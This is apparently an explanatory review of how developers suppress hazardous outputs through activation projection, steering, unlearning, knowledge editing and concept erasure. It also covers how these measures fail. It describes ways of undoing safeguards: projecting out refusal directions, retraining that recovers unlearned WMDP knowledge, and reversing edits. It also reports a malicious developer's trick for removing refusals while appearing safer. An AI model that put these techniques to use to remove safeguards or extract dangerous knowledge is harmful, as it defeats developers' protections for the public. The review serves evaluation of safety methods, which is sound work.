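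These objections are weaker when people plant false details in their own posts, because they have chosen the deception. Frikha and colleagues argue that these users want the changes. Planting false details is harder to justify in research data, where a false occupation or date can mislead analysts. Wen and Li add that false details may point to a real person, who then suffers the harm meant for someone else.

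For chatbots, the case for open substitutes seems stronger. A visible fallback or a safe completion keeps much of the usefulness without deceiving anyone, though it also shows users where the limits are. But a safe completion can mislead if it presents an overview as the whole answer. Yuan and colleagues ask the model to give a reason when it refuses, but in describing a general answer, they don't require the model to say that something is missing.

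## Changing activations while the model runs

A developer can also alter the model's activations while it computes the answer, before it has produced any words. This leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can run the model without the alteration. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on gender, toxic language and image backgrounds, which are easier to label than dangerous knowledge.

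### A concept as a direction

A model's activations at one layer form a list of numbers, often several thousand long. This list, called a *state*, is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Suppose researchers record the states for many toxic and many harmless prompts and average each group. The direction from one average to the other is v, and a state's position along v often indicates whether the prompt was toxic. But some concepts take up several dimensions or follow a curve, as Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*.

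*Projection* deletes the part of a state h that lies along v. If v has length 1, the new state is

h′ = h − (v·h)v,

where v·h is the position of h along v. With v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (3, 1), the position is 2.6 and the new state is (1.44, −1.08), whose position is 0. Every state gets the same position, much as every name in a document might become "[NAME]".

The alternative is to move the state to where a harmless one would be, which researchers call *steering*. The simplest method, *activation addition*, adds a fixed amount of a direction:

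h′ = h + αv.

*Mean matching* chooses the shift so that the average of the source group, say toxic prompts, lands on the average of the target group:

h′ = h + (μ_target − μ_source).

*Mean and covariance matching* also adjusts how widely the states spread and how their numbers vary together, which the covariance matrix Σ records:

h′ = μ_target + A(h − μ_source), with A Σ_source Aᵀ = Σ_target.

In one dimension, A is the target group's standard deviation divided by the source group's. If the source group has mean 5 and standard deviation 2, and the target group has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, a value of 7 becomes 2. Someone who knows any of these three steering maps can normally reverse it, so all three are reversible surrogate mappings. Projection is not reversible because it discards one coordinate.

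In *Keep CALM and Avoid Harmful Content*, Belo, Soares and Guimaraes (2025) apply projection while a model writes. Before the model chooses each word, their program rescales and rotates the last layer's state so that the main directions of harmful answers line up with separate coordinates. It then sets those coordinates to zero and undoes the rotation and rescaling. They tested this by comparing the probabilities that models assigned to safe and harmful answers to the same prompts. A Llama 3 model without safety training gave the harmful answer the higher probability in 78 percent of cases, which fell to 45 percent with 20 directions zeroed, but the safe answers also became much less probable. In the safety-trained version, the figure rose slightly, from 22 to 25 percent, and three Gemma 2 models broke down when five or more directions were removed. People have also used projection to make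 downloadable models less safe by removing their tendency to refuse.

### What LEACE guarantees

If v is the difference between two group averages, projecting it out makes the averages equal. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that equal averages are exactly what it takes to defeat a linear probe, meaning one that multiplies each number in the state by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Their method, also called LEACE, achieves this with the smallest possible change to the states:

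h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

Here μ is the overall average and W rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions. P picks out the directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

The proof uses the fact that a linear probe's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average state. Because the usual measures of error are convex, a probe can do no better on the real states than it would if each were replaced by its group's average. If those averages are equal, no linear probe can beat one that gives every state the same score. In a test on short biographies, linear probes for gender did no better than chance after LEACE, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent.

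Groups with equal averages can still differ in ways that a classifier can detect. Suppose half of group A sits at −1 and half at +1, while all of group B sits at 0. A trained linear probe gives every example the same score, but squaring the values separates the groups perfectly. If the groups are equally large, even a cut-off placed by hand at 0.5 classifies 75 percent of examples correctly. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only probes trained to minimise a convex error.

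He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured this gap on states that four vision models computed from photographs of faces. Their score is the chance that a probe ranks a random image with an attribute above a random image without it, so guessing scores 0.5. After LEACE, linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the images used to fit the method. On new images, linear probes scored 0.538 to 0.554 and nonlinear probes scored 0.863 to 0.903.

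*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that a concept can still leak after activations are changed to defeat log-linear probes, which turn linear scores into probabilities. If a classifier with more than two categories uses the changed activations, its predictions can reveal the concept completely.

This matters for language models because their later layers are nonlinear. Belrose and colleagues suspect that it isn't feasible to block every nonlinear probe without damaging the states, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the states could contain the concept in encrypted form, and erasing it would probably be at least as hard as decrypting it.

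### When a shift makes the original easier to read

In October 2026, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham tested how much trace of toxicity each steering map leaves behind (*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, 2026). They applied the maps to last-layer states of the language model Qwen2.5-7B for a balanced set of toxic and non-toxic prompts, then trained new probes on the changed states. These probes can find traces that a probe trained before the change would miss.

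They compared the three steering maps with a method of their own. An *encoder* compresses each state into a code of 512 numbers, far fewer than the state has. A *decoder* rebuilds a state from the code and a label for the concept. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises statistical dependence between the code and the label. To replace a toxic state, they give the decoder that state's code with the label "non-toxic".

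| Treatment | Fresh probe's accuracy | Accuracy after undoing the map |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | – |
| Mean matching | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Activation addition | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Mean and covariance matching | 71.3% | 84.9% |
| Full replacement | 77.1% | 77.1% (no inverse) |

A prompt's topic alone predicts toxicity with 71.4 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so a method that keeps the topic can hardly push accuracy lower. Covariance matching appears to hide all it can only until its map is reversed, which anyone who knows the map can do. When the researchers reversed it, most of the information came back. Full replacement has no inverse, so it protects better against such a person, although toxicity can still be predicted with 77.1 percent accuracy, which is more than the topic explains.

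Activation addition and mean matching made toxicity easier to detect than in the unchanged states. However, probes trained before the change classed 99.4 percent of the toxic states as non-toxic after activation addition, so a developer relying on them would have thought the toxicity was gone.

The same happened when researchers tried to make Llama-2-7B continue short biographies with words for the target gender.

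| Treatment | Fresh probe recovers original gender | Fresh probe recovers profession | Model favours target-gender words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 56.2% | – |
| Mean matching | 93.8% | 56.2% | 81.4% |
| Activation addition | 99.3% | 56.2% | 92.6% |
| Mean and covariance matching | 89.1% | 54.4% | 90.2% |
| Full replacement | 63.3% | 49.5% | 99.2% |

A one-dimensional example shows how a shift can do this. Two equally large groups are centred at +1 and −1, with random variation of standard deviation 1. A classifier with a cut-off at 0 labels 84 percent of points correctly. Shifting the first group by −4 and the second by +4 moves their centres to −3 and +3. The old classifier then mislabels nearly every point, while a new one is 99.9 percent accurate. Shifts of −2 and +2 would only swap the groups, and a new classifier would still be 84 percent accurate.

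With less regular data, matching the averages exactly can reveal which prompts are toxic. Suppose 90 percent of toxic prompts are at +1 and the rest at −1, and the proportions are reversed for harmless prompts. The averages are 0.8 and −0.8, so mean matching moves each toxic prompt down by 1.6, to −0.6 or −2.6, where there are no harmless prompts. The old cut-off at 0 now classifies every toxic prompt as harmless, but a new nonlinear probe can identify them all. Before the shift, no probe could exceed 90 percent accuracy.

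Both examples require the shift to depend on the group, but Simai and colleagues do not say how they assigned their shifts. They mention a source and a target gender, so they may have moved every state to the opposite group or moved only one group to the other. Adding the same vector to every state could not have helped a fresh probe, because the distances between the states would not change. A shift that depended on the original label therefore probably caused the improvement, though this is an inference. Full replacement probably gave every state the same target gender. If it had swapped the genders, a fresh probe could have recovered nearly all the original ones by reversing the new ones.

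### What full replacement costs

The version of full replacement in the toxicity table could not produce usable text. Simai and colleagues measured fluency by *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between. Under the unaltered model, the test continuations had a perplexity of 3.44 when that model had written them and 2,807 when full replacement had changed every state during generation. Encoding and decoding the states without changing the label did similar damage, so the compression caused the problem rather than the steering.

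A larger code of 2,048 numbers, with training on more positions in each prompt, brought perplexity down to 10.9. It also reduced the average toxicity score of the continuations from 0.163 to 0.050. For their main tests of text generation, the researchers used a gentler formula,

h′ = h + β[d(e(h), c′) − d(e(h), c)],

which keeps the original state and adds only the difference between two decoded versions, one with the target label c′ and one with the source label c. At β = 1, toxicity fell to 0.074 and perplexity rose only to 3.81. At β = 3, toxicity was 0.018, the same as with a strong setting of covariance matching, and the text was slightly more fluent.

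The fresh-probe tests cover only full replacement. The gentler formula keeps the original state as part of the sum, so there is little reason to expect it to hide as much. For toxicity, full replacement made the concept harder for probes to detect but left the model unable to write coherently. The researchers did not report how well probes could detect toxicity in the versions that wrote well. The conflict between hiding the concept and writing well was milder for gender, where full replacement raised perplexity from 2.28 to 8.97.

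### When removal would be complete

Simai and colleagues also prove a condition under which their code would remove a concept completely, even from nonlinear probes, and lose nothing else. Let X be the original state, C the concept, U everything else that determines the state, and Z the code. The theorem assumes that U and C are independent and that together they determine X without ambiguity. It then requires that Z be independent of C and that the decoder rebuild X exactly from Z and C. Under these conditions,

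I(C; Z) = 0 and I(X; Z) = H(X|C) = H(U).

The first equation restates the requirement that the code be independent of the concept. The main result is the second, which shows that the code keeps all the other information. When Z is independent of C, I(X; Z) equals H(X|C) − H(X|Z, C), and the last term is zero because X can be rebuilt exactly from Z and C.

The assumption that U and C are independent rarely holds in real text. If the topic predicts toxicity 71.4 percent of the time, a code that preserves the topic must also reveal something about toxicity. The researchers call the assumption idealised and tested it in a simulation where they gradually tied the concept to one of three other quantities. The code hid the concept throughout and kept the two untied quantities, but it lost more of the third as the tie strengthened.

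Training may also fail to make the code independent of the label. On tweets labeled for race based on dialect, a statistical test found no dependence between code and label in any of 20 samples of 1,000 tweets. With 5,000 tweets per sample, it found dependence in 13 of 20 samples from one dataset and 10 of 20 from another.

He and colleagues studied states computed from 19,237 chest X-rays, which a hospital might share so that others can detect a collapsed lung. The hospital may not want to reveal who had a chest tube, but the two facts are related because doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a tube. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung.

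LEACE made the tube unreadable to a linear probe on the data used to fit it. But among patients with the same diagnosis, attackers could still rank images by whether they showed a tube, with a score of 0.771, down from 0.870 before LEACE. A linear probe's score for the diagnosis also fell, from 0.907 to 0.731. The researchers prove that when the tube and the diagnosis are associated, no method can hide the tube from linear probes both overall and within each diagnosis while keeping a linear signal for the diagnosis. Their alternative equalises the averages only within each diagnosis. It left the tube about as readable within each diagnosis as LEACE did (0.767) but kept the score for the diagnosis at 0.865. An observer can still infer from the diagnosis that a tube is likely.

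### If the model goes on training

The experiments so far kept the models' weights fixed. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues wondered whether a model trained with a concept projected out would learn to encode it nonlinearly instead. In November 2026, Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire reported that this can happen, and that a model can also re-encode the concept in a simpler way.

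The first analysis used a small linear model in which a fixed projection deletes one direction between the encoder and the output layer. One input feature is unwanted but helps the model predict the right answer. Training cannot change the old encoding along the deleted direction, because no error signal passes through the projection there. The remaining error still correlates with the unwanted feature, so training adds the feature to a direction that the output layer already uses. This starts immediately and happens faster the more the feature would help. In one simulation, the correlation between the unwanted feature and a number available to the output layer rose from 0.02 to 0.61. A probe fixed on the old direction misses the new encoding, which a newly trained linear probe can find.

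An obvious remedy is to find the new direction and project it out again at regular intervals. Fel and colleagues tried this in a small nonlinear network:

| Steps between projections | Variation in the feature that a linear probe explains | What happens after another projection |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | 90–93% | Accuracy on the task falls to about 50% |
| 10 or fewer | at most 1.4% | Accuracy stays at about 80% |

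The best possible accuracy without the unwanted feature was 65.2 percent, so the network in the second row was still using it. A nonlinear probe explained 99 percent of the variation. The network had combined the feature with others in a form close to multiplication. If x is the unwanted feature and y is another that is equally often positive and negative, the product xy averages zero whether x is positive or negative, so a linear probe cannot recover x from it. A later nonlinear layer can turn the product back into a form the output layer can use. These figures come from a single run of a toy network.

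The researchers found a similar pattern in DINOv2, a much larger vision model, which they trained to tell land birds from water birds. In the training photographs, land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water. The researchers applied LEACE at a middle layer to hide the background while they continued to train all the weights. At that layer, a newly trained linear probe for the background scored only 0.59, but a nonlinear one scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again.

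In all these cases, the training task rewarded the model for using the hidden feature. In the linear model, re-encoding stops when the feature no longer helps reduce the error. A developer who projects out a hazardous subject and then trains only on unrelated material may therefore see less of the subject return, though Fel and colleagues did not test this.

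## Training a model to give a harmless answer instead

To make a harmless answer persist no matter who runs the model, a developer has to build it into the weights, usually by further training. Training adjusts the weights to lower a score called the *loss*, which measures how far the model is from what the developer wants. If the loss rewards a harmless answer, it can fall even while the model is still able to produce the dangerous one. Methods differ in what they replace the dangerous answer with, and researchers have tested how easily it comes back.

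### What takes the place of the answer

Suppose a developer wants a model to stop telling users that the World Health Organization dates from 1948.

| Method | What the change steers the model towards |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Anything except 1948 |
| Generic text | What a model that had never read about the organisation might write |
| Wrong answers | 1946, 1947 or 1949 |
| Refusal training | "I don't know" |
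| RMU | The same meaningless activations for every forbidden question |
| Circuit breaking | Activations that point away from the original ones |
| ROCR | What the model knows about some other organisation |

*Gradient ascent* doesn't specify a substitute answer. Ordinary training raises the probability that the model gives to its training text, and gradient ascent lowers it for the forget set. The probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1, so any probability taken from "1948" must go to other words, but the loss doesn't determine which ones. The loss also has no lowest value, because the logarithm of a probability keeps falling without limit as the probability approaches zero, so training can keep damaging the model long after the answer has become unlikely. Developers usually add a second loss to preserve performance on the retain set, a combination called *gradient difference*.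 *Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) uses a loss that has a lowest value and is more stable, but it doesn't specify a substitute either.

Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich proposed using generic text as the substitute in 2023. As Deeb and Roger describe the method, it estimates what a model would write if it had never read about Harry Potter, then trains the original model on that estimate. This imitates a reference model that never read about the books, without having to train one. Other researchers later recovered information about the books from the treated model, sometimes just by changing the format of the questions.

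For each multiple-choice question, Deeb and Roger wrote a sentence stating each incorrect option and trained the model on all of these sentences. If this worked perfectly on a question with four years as options and 1948 as the correct answer, the model would give each wrong year a probability of one third and 1948 a probability of zero. Anyone who could see the probabilities would then recognise 1948 as the right answer, because it is the only option the model never chooses.

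How well refusal training works depends heavily on how a user asks. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, trained models to say that they did not know facts about famous people. This lowered the probability of the right answer by 58 percent on direct questions, 34 percent on fill-in-the-blank questions and only 5 percent on multiple choice. Gradient ascent had a similar weakness, lowering that probability by 49 percent on fill-in-the-blank questions and 20 percent on multiple choice. Gradient ascent made "1947" less likely as Stephen King's birth year, but on a multiple-choice question the model only has to write "A", which the training never suppressed.

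### Substitutes inside the model

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) works on activations instead of words. Its loss has two parts:

loss = E_forget ‖h − c·u‖² + α E_retain ‖h − h₀‖².

Here h is the model's state at a chosen layer, and h₀ is the original model's state for the same text. The direction u is random but fixed throughout training, and c sets how far along it the target lies. The first part pulls the state for every forget-set text towards the same point. The second part keeps the states for the retain set where they were, and α sets the weight of this second part.

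RMU's target is a constant stand-in, so if training reached it exactly, the states at that layer would contain nothing about the answer. But the loss applies only to the states the model computes on the training texts, so the weights may still hold the fact.

*Circuit breaking* has no single target. It penalises a state for pointing in the same direction as the original one. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, use a close relative called MLP breaking, which applies the idea to the parts of the model where researchers think it stores much of its factual knowledge. The loss for each state is

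max(0, h·h₀ / ‖h₀‖²).

The loss reaches zero once the angle between the new state and the original is 90 degrees or more. If the original is (2, 0), then (0, 5), (−3, 1) and (−2, 0) all give zero loss. The last of these is the original with its sign reversed, so it contains exactly the same information. Nothing suggests that training finds this solution, but the loss does not rule it out.

Ye and colleagues propose *rank-one concept redirection* (ROCR), which changes the weights within seconds and needs no training. It redirects the model's internal representation of one entity to that of another. In their example, a model asked about Stephen King answers with information about Donald Trump. This should work however the user phrases the question, because ROCR changes the representation of the entity itself. They report that ROCR suppresses knowledge better than the main alternatives and produces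 natural answers. However, those answers are false, and a user who recognises Trump's biography can work out the redirection. They also assume that an attacker can only ask questions in plain language and has no access to the weights.

### When the direction matters

RMU uses a random direction because its designers thought the choice of direction hardly mattered. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that the choice can change the model's general behavior. They trained the model to shift its original states for the forget set by a fixed amount along a direction that represents a concept, such as refusing a request.

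They tested this on WMDP, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and computer security. Guessing gets about 25 percent right. In Llama-3-8B, a random direction and a refusal direction suppressed the knowledge about equally well:

| Direction added | WMDP questions right | General knowledge questions right | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 58.7% | 63.8% | 3.8% |
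| Random | 34.0% | 62.7% | 4.8% |
| Refusal | 31.8% | 62.5% | 100.0% |

The second model is useless, but a developer who looked only at the first two columns would see no reason to prefer one direction to the other. Other directions made models more truthful or changed how they judged the mood of a text. A direction that represents the task of naming a country's capital raised the accuracy of another model, Zephyr-7B, from 24.6 to 69.0 percent when the model received only the country's name.

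A malicious developer could also use this effect to make a model look safer while removing its refusals. When Dang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to delete the refusal direction from its states for hazardous text, its WMDP score fell to 38.4 percent and its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 98.1 to 1.9 percent.

Random directions had little effect on behaviour in most of the tests. But after training with a random direction, Mistral-7B gave no usable answer for 93 percent of the positive film reviews it had to classify. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may only mask the knowledge.

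### The retraining test

Deeb and Roger could not retrain a large model on text in which the World Health Organization was founded in 1949, so they devised a test that needs only the treated model. They collected facts that don't help a model guess one another and divided them into five equal parts. They made the model unlearn all five parts, retrained it on the correct answers to four, and tested it on the fifth.

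Knowing when one event happened does not help a model work out when an unrelated event happened. If retraining on the first brings back the right year for the second, that year must still have been in the weights, because if unlearning had removed it, the model could only have guessed. Retraining reverses a general tendency to withhold this kind of fact, so the model also stops withholding facts that were not in the retraining data.

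They checked this reasoning with randomly generated names and birth years. After training on some of these people, a model that had not previously seen the list scored at most 31.2 percent on the rest, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options.

In the main experiments, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights unlearned three kinds of fact that it had learned in *pretraining*, the long first stage of training on a very large body of text. These were the dates of twentieth-century events, questions from a general exam called MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Each part contained 157 facts, so the model retrained on 628. Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that success did not depend on a single format. They measured

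recovery rate = accuracy of the treated model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

In versions that lowered the model's accuracy on the retain set by at most 5 percent, gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers all had recovery rates of at least 88 percent.

The 88 percent recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scores 60 percent and guessing scores 25 percent, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still have a recovery rate of about 42 percent. A recovery rate of 88 percent corresponds to a score of 52.8 percent, which means the treated model has regained 79 percent of the original model's lead over guessing.

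To test whether the need to preserve other abilities had limited the methods, Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the dates so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 percent, but most of the dates still came back.

The exception was the list of birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had added to the model by *fine-tuning*, a short round of extra training. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35 percent for gradient difference and wrong answers. A model that had never seen the birthdays would achieve about the same low rate, if the original model knew nearly all of them. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to undo. They tested only one dataset added this way, but the result casts doubt on benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then test whether it can forget them, because dangerous knowledge mostly comes from pretraining.

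The test can prove that information is still in the model, but not that it is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. To gauge this risk, Deeb and Roger trained a model to hide some people's birthdays while still giving those of others. The first half of its layers stored the facts, and the second half hid them. The model scored 35 percent on the hidden birthdays, and retraining raised this to 83 percent. The test therefore detected the hidden information in this case, although a model built this way may not resemble one that hides facts for other reasons. The test also does not work for skills such as programming, because practising one part of a skill teaches the rest.

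### Later results

In May 2026, Xiao and colleagues ran the same test on the newer Llama-3.1-8B. Before unlearning, the model correctly answered 57.6 percent of WMDP's computer security questions.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| RMU with both modifications | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP breaking with both modifications | 25.9% | 31.6% |

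The first two rows confirm the 2024 result. Xiao and colleagues explain it by the way activations vary. A few directions account for most of the variation between states, and unlearning mostly moves the states along those. Retraining moves them back along the same directions first. In their simplified analysis, the share of the change that retraining reverses along direction k is about

1 − exp(−c σ_k² T),

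where σ_k² is how much the states vary along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. Suppose the states vary 100 times as much along one direction as along another. By the time retraining has reversed 99 percent of the change along the first, it has reversed less than 5 percent along the second.

The two modifications therefore make unlearning act along the directions with little variation. One, from earlier work, removes the dominant directions from each training step, and the other, which is new, removes them from the loss. With both modifications, a model unlearned with MLP breaking scored 31.6 percent after retraining, not far above guessing, and lost little general knowledge. The new modification alone did little for RMU, which scored 53.9 percent after retraining.

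This is the best result among the recent tests, but stronger attacks could weaken it. In 2024, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model that had been trained to resist fine-tuning. After trying a wider range of training settings, they recovered as much from it as they could from the untreated model.

Other attempts to resist retraining have had partial success. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) unlearns the material in stages. After retraining on the second half of a set of hazardous questions, accuracy on the first half was 30 percent, compared with 45 percent for ordinary RMU. When the halves were swapped, the scores were 43 and 45 percent, so the method barely helped. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) builds a projection into the model and reports that accuracy stayed below 40 percent after retraining, while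 most other methods returned to about 50. Guessing would have scored 35 percent. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) adds random noise to a copy of the weights, then trains the copy to imitate the unlearned model, so it rebuilds its abilities from a teacher that no longer displays the hazardous ones. This made RMU more resistant in all the WMDP tests, but takes considerably more computation than ordinary unlearning.

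Retraining can sometimes restore forgotten knowledge with very little data. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), models that scored zero on the forgotten facts were retrained on a tenth of them and, in the worst case, then scored over 60 percent on the rest. Even retraining on harmless data restored some of the knowledge in most models.

A model can also still reveal the knowledge when asked questions the developer did not anticipate. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) found that between 77 and 87 percent of the models treated with methods such as gradient ascent and NPO still held the facts when questions used new wording. Methods that edited the weights directly generalised better across phrasings but damaged material the model should have kept. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that facts were often easier to recover with questions that take several steps of reasoning than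 with direct ones.

Unlearning can harm what a developer wants to keep. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compared hazardous text with harmless text from the same fields. RMU raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity on the harmless text about a hundredfold but did not change it on unrelated text. A retain set of general text can therefore miss this damage.

### Reversing an edited fact

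*Knowledge editing* replaces one fact in a model with another, for example to update the name of Germany's chancellor. It is the most literal form of substitution in weights, and developers also use it to remove personal details. Many editing methods change a single matrix W by adding a much simpler one:

W′ = W + N.

The original matrix is still part of the sum, so anyone with a copy of it can subtract it and isolate the edit. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) showed that this is often possible without a copy.

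Researchers first trained a model to identify the new answer from the edited matrix alone, without being given the question. It succeeded for 88 to 99 percent of edits, depending on the edited model and the editing method. The researchers then tried to restore the old answers. Any matrix is a sum of simple components that can be ranked by size. An edit has to be strong to override the original fact, so it tends to dominate the largest components. In GPT2-XL, the largest component was almost identical to the edit. Removing a few of the largest components restored the model's original next word for up to 94 percent of edits in GPT2-XL, 80 percent in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63 percent in Qwen2.5.

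The method removed false answers more reliably than it restored the original ones. In GPT-J, only about 2 percent of the false answers remained, but it failed to restore a fifth of the original ones. The main tests used one edit at a time. ROCR also makes a simple change of this kind to the weights, so a similar analysis might reverse it, though Youssef and colleagues did not test that.

Researchers who study how to detect and reverse knowledge edits present their work as a defence against people who plant false information in models, but the same tools would help someone recover a fact that a developer had replaced for safety. An attacker first has to find the edited facts, and *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) reports that simple classifiers can reliably distinguish edited facts from unedited ones using the model's activations and output probabilities. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal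 via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) relies on such detectors to study how to reverse chosen edits without changing the others, given access only to the edited model.

Baser, Yeo and colleagues recovered replaced facts without changing any weights (*The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, November 2026). They trained an addition to the model's input on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others, much as Deeb and Roger retrained on some facts to test the rest. Across three models and five editing methods, it restored the original answer in 80 percent of cases. A version made of ordinary text, which any user could type, restored it in 49 percent, although finding that text required access to the weights. The technique also improved recall in unedited models, by a relative 54 percent. Some of the recovery may therefore come from better recall in general, but the edited models must still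 have contained the original facts to recall them.

### Signs that a model has unlearned something

An attacker who recovers nothing from a treated model may still learn that its developer wanted to hide something. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell original models from versions treated with RMU or NPO. The classifiers were right more than 90 percent of the time, even when the questions had nothing to do with the unlearned material. In an even mix of treated and untreated models, a detector with 90 percent accuracy provides at least 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to tell them apart.

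Unlearning was easiest to detect from the activations just before the output, and it was easier to detect in larger models. According to Papernotes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, a summary of the study, a classifier that saw only text answers to unrelated questions detected RMU 96 percent of the time in a model with 34 billion weights. In a model with 7 billion, it detected RMU 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. NPO was easy to detect from text even in the smaller model because it changed the model's writing more generally.

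An attacker who knows that a model has unlearned something knows where to concentrate effort, and may also learn what it was. Chen and colleagues found that statistics of the outputs can help identify whether a given text belonged to the forget set. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (*Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, 2025) likewise argue that an attacker may be able to infer which items a developer targeted even if no question retrieves them. Du, Wang and colleagues (*Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, 2025) found that unlearning can make it possible to reconstruct the texts themselves.

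For dangerous knowledge, this is probably a smaller problem than recovery, because developers often announce which subjects they restrict. It matters more when the forget set is one person's records, since the existence of a deletion request may itself be sensitive.

### When "hard enough to reach" is enough

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety does not strictly require removing dangerous information from a model's weights, as long as nobody who wants the information can get it out. A harmless substitute answer also only has to make the model a worse source than the alternatives, because an attacker who could find the same facts in a library with less effort gains nothing by retraining a model.

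The argument is strongest when people can only type questions into a company's product, because the company can watch for attacks and improve its defences. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* tested eight methods and found that RMU held up well against simple changes to the prompt, while ELM did not. But hand-written prompts had already worked against RMU. Deeb and Roger prefer removal mainly because developers tend to overestimate how well a model resists attacks they have not tried.

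Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. These customers may be able to do what Deeb and Roger did, so the argument holds only if the company also checks the training data and the finished model.

Training a model to give a harmless answer instead fails for models that anyone can download. Xiao and colleagues note that any user can reverse the unlearning with a small amount of fine-tuning, and that training on a harmless, unrelated task can undo it by accident. Their method makes this harder, but a developer who has released the weights cannot recall them if somebody finds a way around it.

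## Redirecting forbidden concepts in image generators

Image generators raise the same problem, because anyone can download some of them. Stable Diffusion, the model used in most of the research, came with a filter for finished pictures, but users soon learned to switch it off. Researchers therefore began using *concept erasure*, which changes the weights so that the model draws something harmless when a prompt asks for a forbidden person, style or subject. *VisualErase* (2026) describes many of these methods as redirecting the forbidden concept to another one, much as ROCR makes a language model answer about a different person.

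### From noise to a picture

A text-to-image *diffusion model* starts with random noise and turns it into a picture over, say, 50 steps. At each step it estimates which part of the current image is noise and subtracts some of that noise. It learns to do this from captioned pictures with added noise. A text model converts the prompt into embeddings, and *cross-attention* layers feed these into the noise estimate. If the prompt is "a dog", the estimate at each step pushes the image towards a dog. Most generators strengthen the prompt's effect by estimating the noise with and without the prompt and exaggerating the difference, a technique called *guidance*.

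### Training towards an anchor

The permitted concept that takes the place of a forbidden one is the *anchor concept*. A developer might redirect "Barack Obama" to "person", or nudity to "dressed person". Let ε(c) be the noise that the original model estimates for prompt c, and ε′(c) the edited model's estimate for the same unfinished picture. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, give the basic loss as

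loss = ‖ε′(forbidden) − ε(anchor)‖² + ‖ε′(neutral) − ε(neutral)‖².

The first part of the loss trains the edited model to respond to the forbidden prompt as the original model responds to the anchor. The second part keeps its response to a neutral prompt unchanged. If the first part reached zero, "Barack Obama" and "person" would produce the same picture from the same starting noise, and nothing in that picture would come from Obama. But, as with RMU, the loss covers only what the developer trains on, which may not include a prompt that describes Obama without naming him.

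The first methods date from 2023. Concept Ablation redirected a concept to a broader one. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) trained the model to steer away from what the forbidden prompt would normally produce. Forget-Me-Not weakened the model's attention to the forbidden words, and TIME calculated the new weights directly, without training. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) and MACE built on TIME's approach in 2024. Direct calculation is fast. For example, *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to erase 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds.

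TIME's calculation helps to explain why the anchor matters. A cross-attention layer multiplies each embedding by a matrix W. If e is the embedding of the forbidden concept and a that of the anchor, TIME looks for the new matrix W′ that minimises

‖W′e − Wa‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²,

where λ penalises large changes. The solution is

W′ = W + W(a − e)eᵀ / (λ + ‖e‖²).

For any other concept, with embedding x, the layer's output therefore shifts by

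W(a − e) × (e·x) / (λ + ‖e‖²).

The shift is larger when the anchor is far from the forbidden concept and when x resembles it. If all embeddings have length 1 and λ is negligible, a concept with e·x = 0.9 shifts 90 percent as far as the forbidden concept, and one with e·x = 0.1 shifts 10 percent as far. Later methods add terms that protect selected concepts from this shift.

### What the choice of anchor does

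A forbidden concept has no single correct anchor. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) note in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* that "Barack Obama" could become "person", "African American" or "U.S. president", depending on how general the developer wants the replacement to be.

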